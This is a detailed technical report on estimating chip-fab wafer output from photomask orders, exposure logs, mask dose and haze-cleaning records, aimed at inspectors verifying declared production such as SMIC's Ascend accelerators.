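The cost of a mask set is a weak clue to how many wafers the buyer plans to order. A $15 million set adds $150,000 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 100, but only $150 in an order of 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that a 5 nm wafer sells for about $17,500, so the masks add less than 10 percent to that price once the buyer has ordered about 8,600 wafers. A company that wants to make money on an advanced chip presumably expects to sell at least a few thousand wafers' worth.

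Governments may be more willing than companies to buy a mask set for only a few chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Levinson describes a client whose customer made chips for the military. He points out that there are only 19 B-2 bombers, so new electronics for the whole fleet might require 19 chips and some spares. A state could likewise buy a complete mask set to make a small number of accelerators for a secret project.

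### The most one mask can print

Although an order can't show how many wafers a fab made, it can set a limit. A mask can be in only one scanner at a time. Factory schedulers have to plan around this, and *Parallel Machine Scheduling with a Single Resource per Job* (2018) treats it as a strict rule: two jobs that need the same mask can't run at the same time. For any one layer, therefore:

wafers per month ≤ copies of the mask × wafers per hour × hours in the month × share of time in use

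Suppose a fab has one copy of a mask, its scanner prints 150 wafers an hour, and the mask is in use 80 percent of the time. In a 30-day month, the fab can print at most 150 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 = 86,400 wafers with that mask.

Every wafer needs all the layers, so the layer with the lowest limit, often an EUV layer, sets the limit for the product. Cutress gives 175 wafers an hour for an EUV scanner and 300 for other machines. Real EUV speeds can be lower because the scanner must slow down for layers that need more light, so 150 is a reasonable planning figure.

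That estimate is too low for an inspector who wants an upper limit on the fab's output. At Cutress's speeds and with no idle time, one copy of an EUV mask could print 126,000 wafers a month, and one copy of an ArF mask 216,000. ASML has since made its EUV scanners faster, which raises the EUV figure. An inspector should use the speed of the fab's fastest machine and assume that it never stops, unless there is good evidence of the real speed.

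Even the lower figure is far above what a major accelerator requires. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's fabs made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025, and that Nvidia's AI chips accounted for 7.4 percent of them, or roughly 283,000 wafers a year (24,000 a month). Those wafers were spread over at least two die designs. If they had all carried the same design, a single mask set could have printed them in a little over a quarter of its available time.

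Epoch AI's wafer counts are uncertain because Epoch AI estimates them by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly counts for 3 nm are up to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. An error of that size hardly matters when the limit is 3.6 times the demand.

Huawei's needs are smaller still. Even at a yield of one in five, it would need only about 11,000 wafers a month to meet its 2026 target. One mask set could produce 86,400 wafers a month, nearly eight times that number, and SMIC's ArF masks have a higher limit. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm capacity to 165,000 wafers a month. If TSMC made only one product, two copies of its mask set could cover all of that capacity.

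In an ordinary fab, scanner numbers, memory supply or packaging capacity will nearly always limit production before the mask does. The mask's limit could still reveal a very large lie or a typing error in reported production, and it would be more useful if an agreement let a fab use its masks for only a few hours a week.

### Why fabs buy second copies

Fabs buy duplicate masks even though one copy can print many wafers. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that no longer competes at the leading edge, began running two copies of some masks at once at its Fab 8 in New York state. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) gives two main reasons. The fab wanted to improve productivity in lithography and to have a backup if a mask was damaged or had to be sent away for repair or cleaning.

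Duplicate masks raise productivity mostly by reducing waiting. Wafers usually travel in batches of 25, and a scanner that prints 150 wafers an hour needs ten minutes per batch. If two batches of the same product reach two scanners together and there is only one mask, one batch has to wait until the other is finished and the fab has moved the mask across. In Kasprowicz's cost model, an hour on an immersion scanner costs $1,776 and an hour on an EUV scanner costs $3,653. At his mask prices, a duplicate would pay for itself if it saved 93 hours of idle time on the immersion machine or 137 hours on the EUV machine, less than six days in either case.

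Two copies of a mask are of little use if both end up at the same scanner. This sometimes happened at Fab 8 because an automatic system delivered masks to any machine that requested them. Kyaw and colleagues solved the problem with "inhibits", entries in the factory's production software that block a mask from being used on a given scanner. The inhibits restricted the first copy to half of the scanners and the second copy to the other half. The system now applies these rules automatically and has safeguards for when the fab adds a new mask or scanner.

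An inspector could use such a list to check a fab's explanation for its duplicates. If a fab said that the second copy was a spare, but its software had assigned half the scanners to that copy, the inspector would have reason to question the explanation. The list would not show how many wafers the fab had printed with either copy. Kyaw and colleagues give no production figures, so an inspector can't use their account to work out how busy a fab has to be before it buys a second copy.

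Fabs that use EUV masks without pellicles have another reason to order duplicates. Ezequiel Russell, a senior director of mask technology at the memory maker Micron, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that Micron uses no pellicles on its EUV masks because they slow the scanners too much. Micron therefore has to clean the masks more often, and needs duplicates to keep the scanners running while a mask is away for cleaning or inspection. A logic fab that makes large accelerators may decide to use pellicles. Levinson thinks a fab would probably want one for an 800 mm² GPU, where one speck could ruin the whole die.

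The number of copies of a mask is a poor guide to output. Five copies of every mask would raise the limit on output to 432,000 wafers a month, more than twice TSMC's planned capacity for all 3 nm products. The fab may have bought the extra copies only to avoid delays. If it duplicated only the 19 EUV masks of an N3E set, the limit at Cutress's speeds would rise from 126,000 wafers a month to 216,000. More copies of those masks would not raise it further, because each of the other layers would still have only one mask. Duplicates do suggest that the fab expects regular production, since few customers would pay for spare masks for a test chip.

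### Replacement orders

Replacement orders look more promising than first orders because they depend partly on how much a mask is used. In *Advanced Binary Film for 193nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32nm Node*, Nozawa, Shishido and colleagues at Hoya, a Japanese maker of mask blanks, multiply the cost of making a mask by how often the chipmaker has to remake it. They name damage from cleaning and light as limits on a mask's life. Russell calls EUV masks a recurring cost for the same reason.

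An inspector who knew how many wafers a mask could print before it wore out could roughly estimate production from the number of worn-out masks. Suppose a fab wore out four copies of one EUV mask in a year. They would have printed 80,000 wafers in total if each lasted 20,000 wafers, or 240,000 if each lasted 60,000.

An uncertainty of that size is realistic. In the 2025 survey discussed in the *Expert Panel* article, 57 percent of participants said pellicles could extend an EUV mask's life by up to three times. Experience also seems to vary between companies. TSMC expected its EUV masks to last roughly as long as its optical masks by 2021, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update*, but industry panels in 2025 still described EUV masks as shorter-lived. An inspector would need figures from the specific fab, and preferably for the specific layer. SMIC's optical masks usually last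 longer than EUV masks, so it should order fewer replacements and leave less of this evidence.

Fabs place many later orders for reasons other than wear. A technician can drop a mask on its first day, and the fab will need another even though the first printed almost nothing. Designers also revise their chips, which requires new masks. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators had low packaging yields at first, and that a mask change had resolved the problem by late 2024. An observer who took those new masks for replacements of worn ones would have inferred heavy production while Nvidia was still trying to get production going.

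A fab may buy a complete new mask set for an old product. TSMC lets customers move a 7 nm design to its 6 nm process without changing the die size. The newer process uses fewer masks, so the customer needs a new set. Patel and Ahmad describe a similar route from 5 nm to 4 nm. A company also needs another set when it starts making a chip at a second site, though this set may be an exact copy of the first.

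The mask data can separate some of these cases. If the pattern file is identical to the old one, the new mask is a duplicate or a replacement; otherwise, the order is for a revision or a move to another process. Changed files for five wiring layers suggest a revision, while changed files for the whole set suggest a new process.

Pattern files don't show whether a mask is worn out, broken or still in use, so the inspector would have to see the old plate. Cracks would support a claim of damage, and the right kind of wear would support a claim of long use. If the fab couldn't produce the old plate or prove it had been destroyed, the inspector should assume the fab now has two copies of the mask.

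### Reading an order history

Suppose SMIC declares an Ascend chip and says it prints 11,000 wafers a month. Its records show orders for a full set of 92 masks in March, second copies of the 20 finest layers in September, five changed wiring masks in November, and one more copy of a transistor mask in January.

The March order shows that SMIC had the means to make the chip from the spring onward, but no finished wafers should have appeared before June. With one copy of the mask for most layers, SMIC could print at most 216,000 wafers a month. That limit is so high that almost any declaration would fall within it, including SMIC's. The September duplicates don't change the limit, but they give the inspector a reason to ask whether production rose in the autumn or SMIC only wanted spares.

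The changed files in November point to a revision. SMIC might keep making the old version as well, so the inspector should ask what happened to the five replaced masks. The January order used an unchanged file, which could mean wear, breakage or extra capacity. If SMIC hands over a cracked plate, the order isn't evidence of volume. If the plate is merely old, the inspector would want the scanner logs to see how many wafers it had printed.

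## Counting wafers from mask exposure records

Fabs log mask use mainly to protect their wafers. Deposits can grow on a mask as light passes through it and then print as defects, so fabs need to know when to clean or inspect it. An inspector can use the same logs to estimate production, because each wafer of a given product takes a fixed number of exposures.

### What goes into the log

The most useful logs have an entry for every use of a mask. Haskins and Xia propose a database that links masks to scanners and wafers, in which the fab's production software adds an entry whenever staff use, clean or inspect a mask. The database can then calculate how many times the fab has used the mask since its last cleaning, since its last inspection and over its life.

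With a log like this, an inspector could count the wafer numbers listed for a mask. If the fab printed a layer badly, stripped off the resist and printed it again, the same wafer number would appear twice, and the inspector could leave out the repeat.

Other systems keep only a running total. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2008), in *System and method for haze control in semiconductor processes*, describe one for Samsung's memory-chip factory in Austin, Texas. When a batch of wafers reaches a scanner, the software looks up the exposure time, the number of wafers, the number of exposures per wafer and an adjustment factor for that scanner. It works out how much light the mask will receive and adds the result to the mask's total. The engineers don't print an equation, but the obvious one is:

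light added = exposure time × wafers × exposures per wafer × scanner factor

For example, a batch of 25 wafers with 80 exposures each and 0.1 seconds of light per exposure requires 25 × 80 × 0.1 = 200 seconds of light. If the scanner's factor is 1.05, perhaps because its light is slightly stronger than average, the software adds 200 × 1.05 = 210 to the total.

An inspector who found a total of 210,000 could divide it by 8.4, the amount added per wafer, and get 25,000 wafers. But this works only if the fab never changed its settings. A 10 percent longer exposure would add 10 percent more to the total for the same number of wafers. The inspector would do better to ask for the four numbers used to calculate each addition.

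The Samsung total is also calculated, since nothing in the system measures the light. If someone set the software to 40 exposures per wafer when the true number was 80, the total would grow at half the correct rate. *Photolithography system and method of monitoring the same* (Ahn, Hwang and colleagues, 2007), a Samsung Electronics patent, connects the dose calculator to the exposure machine. That might make a false setting harder to sustain, though the fab would still control both devices.

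Mask storage produces a separate set of records. Fabs keep masks in automated cabinets called stockers. Another patent, Brooks Automation's *Reticle management system*, describes a central database that tracks masks going in and out of the stockers. For each mask, the database holds the number of retrievals and returns, the dates of the latest ones and the people responsible. Anyone who takes out a mask has to state the purpose, such as printing, inspection or repair.

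The number of times a mask is retrieved doesn't show how many wafers it printed, because it may print one batch or fifty before it goes back. Retrieval records can still contradict an exposure log. If the log records a mask printing 500 wafers on Tuesday but the stocker database shows the mask in storage all week, one of the records is wrong. Inspectors can't assume the stocker database is tamper-proof, because the Brooks design allows supervisors to alter some of the information.

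### Whether fabs really keep these records

The Samsung application is better evidence of working practice than most patents. It names the factory's own software and inspection machines and describes how staff adjusted the cleaning equipment, so at least part of the system was probably running. But it was filed in 2006 and concerns memory chips.

More recent evidence comes from the rules for connecting machines to a factory's main computer. SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)*, usually known as E109, covers scanners, mask inspection machines and stockers, and includes standard messages for checking a mask's identity and tracking its use. SEMI first published E109 in 2001, last made technical changes to it in 2017 and reapproved it in June 2023.

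PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard* says that E109 is required for mask-handling equipment in 300 mm fabs and that the machine reports when it has allocated a mask to a batch of wafers. PDF Solutions sells software for E109, so it has a reason to emphasise the standard's importance, but its customers run these fabs and would notice if the claim were false.

Accounts from chipmakers and suppliers are consistent with this. At GlobalFoundries, Kyaw and colleagues could block a particular mask from being used on a particular scanner, which requires the production software to track both. camLine, another software company, describes mask-management systems that track usage counts and cleaning schedules. *Comprehensive EUV fab data management solution bridging reticle and wafer inspections* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines mask and wafer inspection data, partly to find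 defects that change as the fab exposes and handles a mask.

A modern fab therefore almost certainly knows which mask it used on which batch. It may not keep a count of individual exposures, and it may not keep either record for years. E109 standardises what machines report, but a fab may see little reason to store old reports once it has shipped the wafers. An agreement would need to specify how long fabs must keep these records.

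Inspectors might also record E109 messages as they leave the scanner, a fairly practical version of the instruments Baker suggested attaching to chip-making machines. To deceive inspectors, the fab would then have to falsify the messages as the scanner sends them instead of editing a database months later.

### Counters that return to zero

In the Samsung system, a mask's total returns to zero after each cleaning. This helps the factory schedule the next cleaning, but it makes the current reading almost useless as a measure of output.

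Suppose a fab has cleaned a mask three times. The counter in this example counts exposures, to keep the numbers simple.

| Period | Exposures in the period | Exposures since the mask was new |
|---|---|---|
| New to first cleaning | 403,000 | 403,000 |
| First to second cleaning | 377,000 | 780,000 |
| Second to third cleaning | 390,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Third cleaning to today | 130,000 | 1,300,000 |

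An inspector who read the counter today would see 130,000, a tenth of the true total. The inspector would need the event history, including the reading just before each reset, to recover the rest. Haskins and Xia's design avoids this problem by keeping a lifetime count as well as the count since the last cleaning.

Samsung also records how many times it has cleaned each mask, but this doesn't show how many exposures the mask has had. A mask becomes due for cleaning after either a set time or a set dose, so the fab may have cleaned it after 400,000 exposures or after 4,000.

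There may be another gap when the factory is busy. The Samsung software normally blocks a mask that has passed its limit, but if production can't spare the mask, the factory may keep printing with it and inspect it every day until there is time to clean it. In Chen and colleagues' flow chart, the software skips the dose calculation once a mask reaches the threshold. If the software really works that way, an inspector relying on the total would miss the wafers printed during such an overrun.

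The factory copies mask records from its production server to a second server, which feeds the web page that staff use to plan cleaning. An inspector could ask for both versions. The two should match if neither was altered, but a fab that had edited one might have forgotten to edit the other.

### From exposures to wafers

The conversion is a single division:

wafers = field exposures ÷ exposures per wafer

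The mask in the table has made 1.3 million exposures. About 65 whole fields fit on a 300 mm wafer when each field holds one die of roughly 800 mm², the size of the largest accelerator dies. If each wafer takes 65 exposures, the fab has printed 20,000 wafers with this mask.

Many fabs also print partial fields around the edge, where part of the pattern extends past the wafer. They do this because a bare strip at the edge would etch and polish at a different rate from the patterned area and could spoil the dies beside it. If the fab adds 15 partial fields, each wafer takes 80 exposures, and 1.3 million exposures correspond to only 16,250 wafers.

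The number of exposures per wafer can be higher still. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, a specification for an EUV scanner, gives the machine's speed for wafers with 96 exposures of the full 26 by 33 mm field. At 96 exposures per wafer, the same log would correspond to about 13,500 wafers, a third fewer than at 65.

A fab could understate its output by claiming to print edge fields that it actually leaves blank. If it claimed 80 fields per wafer but printed only 65, it would hide 3,750 of its 20,000 wafers, even if every entry in its exposure log were genuine. An inspector could catch this in a few minutes by counting the fields on a patterned wafer, where the grid is visible.

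A fab may print the edge fields on some layers and skip them on others, so the inspector should check each layer separately. The scanner's job file lists where to place each exposure, so it would show which layers include the edge fields.

An inspector who applied an exposures-per-wafer figure from an older 200 mm fab to a 300 mm fab would get about twice the true number of wafers. *The Case of the “Growing” Reticle Defect at 193-nm Lithography* (Bhattacharyya, Volk and colleagues, 2003) estimates that a mask in a 300 mm fab receives roughly twice as many exposures as one in a 200 mm fab, because the larger wafer has more fields.

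### From wafers to dies

TechSpot notes that many large GPUs and AI accelerators are close to the maximum size that a scanner can print in one exposure. For chips that large, each exposure prints one die. If the fab in the example makes an 800 mm² accelerator and leaves the wafer edge blank, its 1.3 million exposures have printed 1.3 million dies.

If the same log were for a phone chip with six dies in each field, the 1.3 million exposures would print 7.8 million dies, still on 20,000 wafers. The number of dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 would fall in between if two of its dies share a field.

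A partial field at the wafer's edge is too small for a complete 800 mm² accelerator die, so only the 65 whole fields on each wafer count, and 16,250 wafers carry about 1.06 million accelerator dies. A partial field may still contain some complete phone dies. If each of the 15 edge fields holds two, a wafer carries 65 × 6 + 15 × 2 = 420 phone dies, and 16,250 wafers carry about 6.8 million.

The number of exposures per wafer is ambiguous when an accelerator die is somewhat smaller than the maximum. For the 665 mm² dies of the Ascend 910C, the fab can narrow the exposure to the size of the die and fit roughly 80 whole dies on a wafer. A record of 80 exposures per wafer could therefore mean 80 dies, or 65 dies and 15 useless fragments. Over 16,250 wafers, the difference is almost a quarter of a million dies. To resolve it, the inspector needs a map of the wafer as well as the number of exposures.

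A mask log can show how many dies were printed but not how many worked, because a die with a fatal defect takes as many exposures as a good one.

### Comparing the masks in a set

The strongest check within the records is to compare the counts for different masks. Every finished wafer has been exposed through the whole set, so for an Ascend chip with 92 masks, all 92 counts should imply nearly the same number of wafers. This also holds for multiple patterning, because if the fab splits one layer between three masks, each wafer still has to be exposed through all three.

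The counts won't match exactly, even in an honest fab. Each ordinary cause of a mismatch leaves a different pattern that an inspector can look for.

| Reason | Effect on the counts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rework, when a fab strips and reprints a bad layer | One layer runs high | The same wafer number appears twice for that layer |
| Scrap | Later layers run lower | The missing wafers appear in scrap records |
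| Test wafers | Some layers run high | The extra wafers never reach the remaining layers |
| Duplicate masks | Each copy runs low | The copies add up to the count for other layers |
| Unfinished wafers | Early layers run ahead | The wafers are in the fab |
| A design revision | Old and new wiring masks each run low | The two versions add up to the count for unchanged layers |

A few masks may also have twice the usual exposure count because the fab uses them at two steps in the process. The list of process steps should show this.

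Unfinished wafers can cause by far the largest gap when a product is new. Suppose SMIC starts 11,000 Ascend wafers a month and each takes three months to finish. After six months, the first mask has printed 66,000 wafers and the last only 33,000, even though nobody has hidden anything. To allow for this, the inspector could compare the first mask's count for January to March with the last mask's count for April to June. After three years the gap would still be 33,000 wafers, but that would be only about 8 percent of the 396,000 printed by the first mask.

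Test wafers are a small problem for an established product. At Samsung's Austin factory, a new mask prints three batches before it enters full use, or 75 wafers at 25 per batch. Test wafers can be a much larger share of the total for a new process. ASML (2026) announced in September that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on its newest EUV scanners. That figure includes machine testing, research and production, so an inspector couldn't use it to estimate how many processors Intel had printed.

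Duplicate masks are easy to account for if the inspector knows about them. Two copies that share the work, as at GlobalFoundries, might each print about half of the wafers. If the records show 10,000 wafers for one mask and 20,000 for every other layer, the most likely explanation is a second copy, and the inspector should ask to see it and its records. This comparison could also reveal a duplicate that the fab had left off its inventory.

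How closely the counts should agree depends on the fab's rework and scrap rates, which fabs rarely publish. If both rates are a few percent, the counts for most masks for an established product should agree within perhaps 5 or 10 percent, after the inspector allows for unfinished wafers. With individual wafer numbers, the inspector could explain most of the remaining differences wafer by wafer.

Suppose a fab prints 30,000 wafers but declares 20,000. To hide the difference, it has to remove a third of the uses from the records of all 92 masks and any duplicates, across many scanners. If it misses one mask, that mask's records will show 30,000 wafers while the records of the other 91 show 20,000. Genuine errors, such as a broken barcode reader or a wrong setting, should also stand out, because they usually affect a few masks or one scanner.

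But if every entry sits in one database and carries a wafer number, a competent cheat could delete all the entries for 10,000 wafers with a single command instead of editing the records mask by mask. The records for all 92 masks would then show the same count of 20,000. Agreement between layers is therefore weak evidence against tampering by someone who controls the whole database, although it is good evidence against careless editing.

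The check becomes much stronger if some of the counts come from other sources. The scanners may have their own logs, and the stockers have retrieval dates. Inspectors may also have saved a copy of the records on an earlier visit, and later deletions wouldn't affect that copy. None of this would reveal a second, undeclared mask set, which could print accelerators while the records for the declared masks stayed consistent. To detect one, the inspectors would have to reconcile the output of the whole factory.

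### Turning exposures into mask dose

Inspectors also need a way to compare the exposure log with the mask itself. Physical changes in a mask depend on the mask dose, the light energy it has received per unit area, so the first step is to calculate the dose it receives when one wafer is exposed.

An ArF scanner shrinks the image fourfold in both directions. A pattern on the mask therefore covers 4 × 4 = 16 times the area of its image on the wafer. If the optics passed all of the light, a square centimetre of mask would receive one-sixteenth of the energy that reaches a square centimetre of resist. The optics lose some light on the way, so the mask has to receive more to make up for it. This gives:

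mask dose per wafer ≈ exposures per wafer × wafer dose ÷ (16 × optical transmission)

The wafer dose is the energy per unit area that the resist needs in one exposure. Optical transmission is the fraction of the light that gets from the mask to the wafer.

ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, the specification for an immersion scanner, gives the fourfold reduction, but the remaining numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a wafer takes 80 exposures, the resist needs 30 mJ/cm² and half of the light gets through:

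80 × 30 ÷ (16 × 0.5) = 300 mJ/cm², or 0.3 J/cm²

At that rate, a mask that has printed 20,000 wafers has received 6 kJ/cm².

The estimated wafer count depends heavily on the optical transmission. If only 40 percent of the light got through, each wafer would expose the mask to 0.375 J/cm², and a dose of 6 kJ/cm² would correspond to 16,000 wafers. An inspector shouldn't rely on a general figure when the fab could measure the light at the mask and at the wafer. The measurement would have to cover every scanner that used the mask, or at least each scanner model.

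The wafer dose also varies between layers, because fabs use different resists and print different features on them. With the other assumptions unchanged, printing 20,000 wafers would expose the mask to 4 kJ/cm² for a layer that needs 20 mJ/cm² and to 8 kJ/cm² for a layer that needs 40 mJ/cm², even though both masks printed the same wafers. The inspector therefore has to convert each mask's dose into a wafer count before comparing layers.

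The inspector can avoid some of the earlier uncertainty by comparing dose with exposures directly. Under these assumptions, each exposure gives the mask 3.75 mJ/cm², so 1.3 million exposures give it about 4.9 kJ/cm², whether the fab printed 65 or 80 fields per wafer. The inspector can therefore check the logged exposures against the mask's dose without knowing how many wafers they represent. A fab that hid wafers by claiming false edge fields would pass this test, because its exposure count would be correct.

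### High-NA fields and larger masks

The newest EUV scanners, called "High-NA" machines, will change this arithmetic for some layers. They collect light over a wider range of angles and can print finer features. According to Bits&Chips' *Intel challenges ASML and others to make bigger high NA masks*, ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss made this work by doubling the reduction in one direction, so the image shrinks fourfold one way and eightfold the other. A standard 6-inch mask can therefore print only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual field.

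If a die fits inside the half-size field, one mask can print the layer, but each wafer needs about 130 exposures to cover the same area as 65 full fields. An inspector who divided 1.3 million exposures by 65 would report 20,000 wafers when the fab had printed 10,000.

Takehisa (2024) notes in *Throughput simulations of the two-mask stage for high-NA EUV scanners* that the scanner needs two masks to print a layer of an 800 mm² accelerator die. In this process, called stitching, each mask prints half of the die, and the two patterns have to join accurately in the middle. Each mask makes about 65 exposures per wafer, so dividing one mask's exposure count by 65 gives the approximate number of wafers. Adding the two masks' counts first would count each wafer twice.

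An inspector who is used to duplicate masks could easily double-count wafers printed with stitched masks. If two masks have each printed 20,000 wafers, the total is 40,000 wafers for duplicates but only 20,000 for stitched masks, because every wafer needs both stitched masks. The inspector can tell the two types apart by comparing the patterns, which are identical on duplicates and different on stitched masks. Stitched masks should also have nearly equal counts, which duplicates need not have.

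In September 2026, two groups announced plans for larger masks. TSMC (2026) and ASML began an industry effort to introduce 12-inch masks. Intel is working with ASML on 6-by-12-inch masks, which would restore the full 26 by 33 mm field without stitching, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed*. A large accelerator would again need one mask per layer and about 65 exposures per wafer.

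The factor of 16 in the dose formula also becomes 32, because a High-NA mask pattern covers 4 × 8 = 32 times the area of its image. The table compares the possible arrangements, assuming the same wafer dose and optical transmission for each.

| Arrangement | Masks for the layer | Exposures per wafer for each mask | Wafers if one mask has made 1.3 million exposures | Mask dose per wafer compared with a standard scanner |
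|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scanner, full field | 1 | 65 | 20,000 | Same |
| High-NA, die fits the half field | 1 | about 130 | 10,000 | Same |
| High-NA, stitched die | 2 | 65 | 20,000 | Half |
| High-NA, larger mask | 1 | 65 | 20,000 | Half |

The doses in the last column are only for comparison. EUV optics are mirrors that each absorb some of the light, so an inspector couldn't use the 50 percent transmission from the ArF example to calculate an actual EUV dose.

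A product may well mix these arrangements. Intel already uses High-NA for selected layers of some laptop processors and ordinary scanners for the rest. Making an accelerator the same way might take 65 exposures per wafer with most masks and 130 with a few. The inspector would then have to convert each mask's exposure count to wafers separately, and the resulting wafer counts should still agree.

Takehisa has proposed a scanner that holds both masks of a stitched pair at once. In his simulations, it processes wafers about 1.5 times as fast as a machine that has to swap masks. Because two masks would always be in the scanner, a log would need to record which one the scanner used for each exposure, not just which masks were loaded.

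Inspectors have several years to prepare for most of this. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, at first with the existing 6-inch masks. TSMC and ASML aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and to be ready to use them in production by 2033. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so its Ascend masks should keep the standard field and the fourfold reduction.

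## Haze and cleaning histories

ArF masks build up deposits called haze, and EUV masks collect particles, so both need cleaning. Fabs record these cleanings, partly because a mask can survive only a limited number of them. An inspector could estimate how many wafers a mask has exposed by multiplying the number of cleanings by the usual number of wafers between them, then compare the estimate with the exposure log. The estimate would be poor because masks get dirty at widely varying rates, but a cleaning history can still expose some false claims.

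### How haze forms

Haze is mostly ammonium sulfate, a salt that farmers use as fertiliser. It can form when ammonia meets sulfuric acid:

2 NH₃ + H₂SO₄ → (NH₄)₂SO₄

Mask makers clean masks with sulfuric acid and ammonia solutions, which leave traces on the surface. More contaminants come from the fab's air, the pellicle's glue and the box that holds the mask. *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, a case study by Entegris, an American company that sells mask-storage equipment, sorts the contaminants into moisture, acids, bases and organic compounds. The contaminants do little harm until the laser's light breaks some of their chemical bonds and starts a reaction that forms crystals. Moisture makes the crystals grow faster.

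The first crystals form at "seed sites" such as repaired spots, flaws in the glass and the edges of the chrome pattern, according to *Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze* (Zavecz and Kasprowicz, 2007). Early deposits can be only about 100 nm across and let some light through. As they grow larger and darker, they scatter or block enough light to print features at the wrong size in every field. Chen and colleagues write that haze at Samsung's Austin factory could cause massive losses within days.

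Besides exposure, Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the mask's materials, its container, the fab's air, cleaning residue and possibly time as influences on how fast haze forms. Entegris notes that the reaction continues after the mask goes back into storage, so two masks that have printed the same number of wafers may need cleaning at different times if one was kept in a damper box. Wavelength also matters, since industry surveys found haze about ten times as often on 193 nm masks as on 248 nm masks, which fabs use for coarser layers.

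### How a fab finds haze

The direct way to find haze is to scan the mask with an inspection machine. In 2007, Zavecz and Kasprowicz reported that a scan took more than three hours and detected haze only after a good deal had built up. A scan can also miss haze on the back of the mask. Semiconductor Digest describes growth on the glass side that the usual inspection of the patterned side through the pellicle missed. The growth appeared after less than 1 kJ of exposure. If that means 1 kJ/cm², the mask had printed fewer than about 3,300 wafers by then, at the 0.3 J/cm² per wafer assumed earlier.

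Zavecz and Kasprowicz proposed looking at printed wafers instead. The fab prints a test wafer at a range of focus and exposure settings, then measures nine places in each of 15 fields. At three seconds each, the 135 measurements take about seven minutes. If one part of the field needs more light than it used to, haze may be blocking some of the light.

A fab can compensate for mild haze by increasing the exposure. An inspector might therefore find exposure settings that rise gradually for months and fall after each cleaning. That pattern would support a claim that the fab had used the mask heavily, although a film on the scanner's lens can have a similar effect.

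Samsung's engineers looked for defects that repeat at the same position in every field, since these usually come from the mask. Scanning as few as ten fields detected these defects reasonably well. They extended the scan to the extreme edges of the die because haze tended to appear first in the corners of the field. Their software stored the coordinates of known defects for each mask and flagged new ones.

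Those coordinates could help an inspector work out which copy of a mask printed a wafer, because small flaws differ between copies. Suppose SMIC declared only one copy of an Ascend mask, but some wafers lacked that copy's known flaws. SMIC might have repaired the mask, or it might have a second copy. The inspector would need to examine the wafers before later layers covered the pattern.

### Why the pellicle comes off

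Haze on the patterned side lies under the pellicle, where cleaning fluid can't reach it. To remove it, the fab or mask shop has to take off the pellicle, dissolve the leftover glue, wash and rinse the mask, inspect it and mount a new pellicle. At Samsung, one machine mainly cleaned the glass side, while another immersed the whole mask, with the pellicle removed, for a final clean. The fab ran a test batch of wafers before returning the mask to full production.

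A full cleaning should leave matching records of the mask being out of use, a new pellicle, an inspection and a test batch. Some fabs send masks to outside firms for cleaning, and those firms' invoices would be harder for the fab to alter than its own records.

A cleaning entry doesn't always mean a mask got dirty through use. Chen and colleagues say that conventional cleaning tended to add contaminants and that masks repeatedly failed inspection afterwards. Two cleanings in one week might therefore be a failed attempt and a retry. Samsung improved the process partly by lengthening one chemical step by 25 percent and tripling the rinse time, so the number of repeat cleanings presumably fell even if output didn't.

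Cleaning can also change how soon haze returns. In Semiconductor Digest's *Haze and sun for mask symposium*, Franklin Kalk of the mask maker DuPont warned that removing pellicle glue leaves sulfate ions, which help new haze form. Jaehyuck Choi of Samsung reported that one cleaning procedure instead left a protective layer that slowed haze. An inspector therefore can't assume that a mask's second interval between cleanings represents as many wafers as its first.

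### The Inotera trial

Storage conditions alone can change the number of wafers a mask prints between cleanings severalfold. The Taiwanese memory maker Inotera cleaned its 193 nm masks so often that it sometimes had to buy duplicates to meet demand. It tried an Entegris system that blew very clean, dry air through the mask boxes in storage and used a built-in purifier to protect the masks as they moved around the fab.

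The original goal was to print 20,000 wafers before a mask needed its first cleaning. Entegris reports that its system more than quadrupled the number of wafers printed between cleanings, and that Inotera raised the goal to 70,000. Nitrogen cabinets and simpler air systems also helped, but less. The trial also included an intermittent air supply, which was impractical because it took up too much of the storage robot's time.

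Entegris was selling the system, and its case study doesn't give the number of masks tested or the spread of the results. Still, Inotera found the improvement convincing enough to choose the system for all the phase-shift masks (which sharpen the image by altering the timing of the light waves) at a new fab in June 2007. *Reticle haze control* (Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier, 2010), written by Entegris staff, describes low-humidity storage as an industry standard. Entegris had a product to sell then too, but the chemistry gives good reason to expect dry storage to work.

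For an inspector, a fourfold change matters more than the exact figures. Suppose a fab cleans a mask every 10,000 wafers in ordinary storage and every 40,000 in dry air. Five cleanings would represent 50,000 wafers in the first case and 200,000 in the second. If the fab installed dry storage halfway through the mask's life, cleanings would become rarer even if production rose. The inspector would need to find out when the storage changed and check which masks the change covered.

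### Cleaning by the calendar

Many cleanings happen on schedule, before anyone sees haze. Samsung's Austin factory inspected each production mask every 14 days, whatever its dose. For the separate dose and time limits on cleaning, Chen and colleagues give these example thresholds:

| Share of dose limit used | Share of time limit used | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | Below 83% | Continue production |
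| 75–89% | 83–92% | Request a cleaning |
| 90–100% | 93–100% | Clean immediately |
| Above 100% | Above 100% | Block the mask |

The 14-day inspections are almost useless for estimating output, because a mask in production status would be inspected about 26 times a year whether it printed 100 wafers or 100,000.

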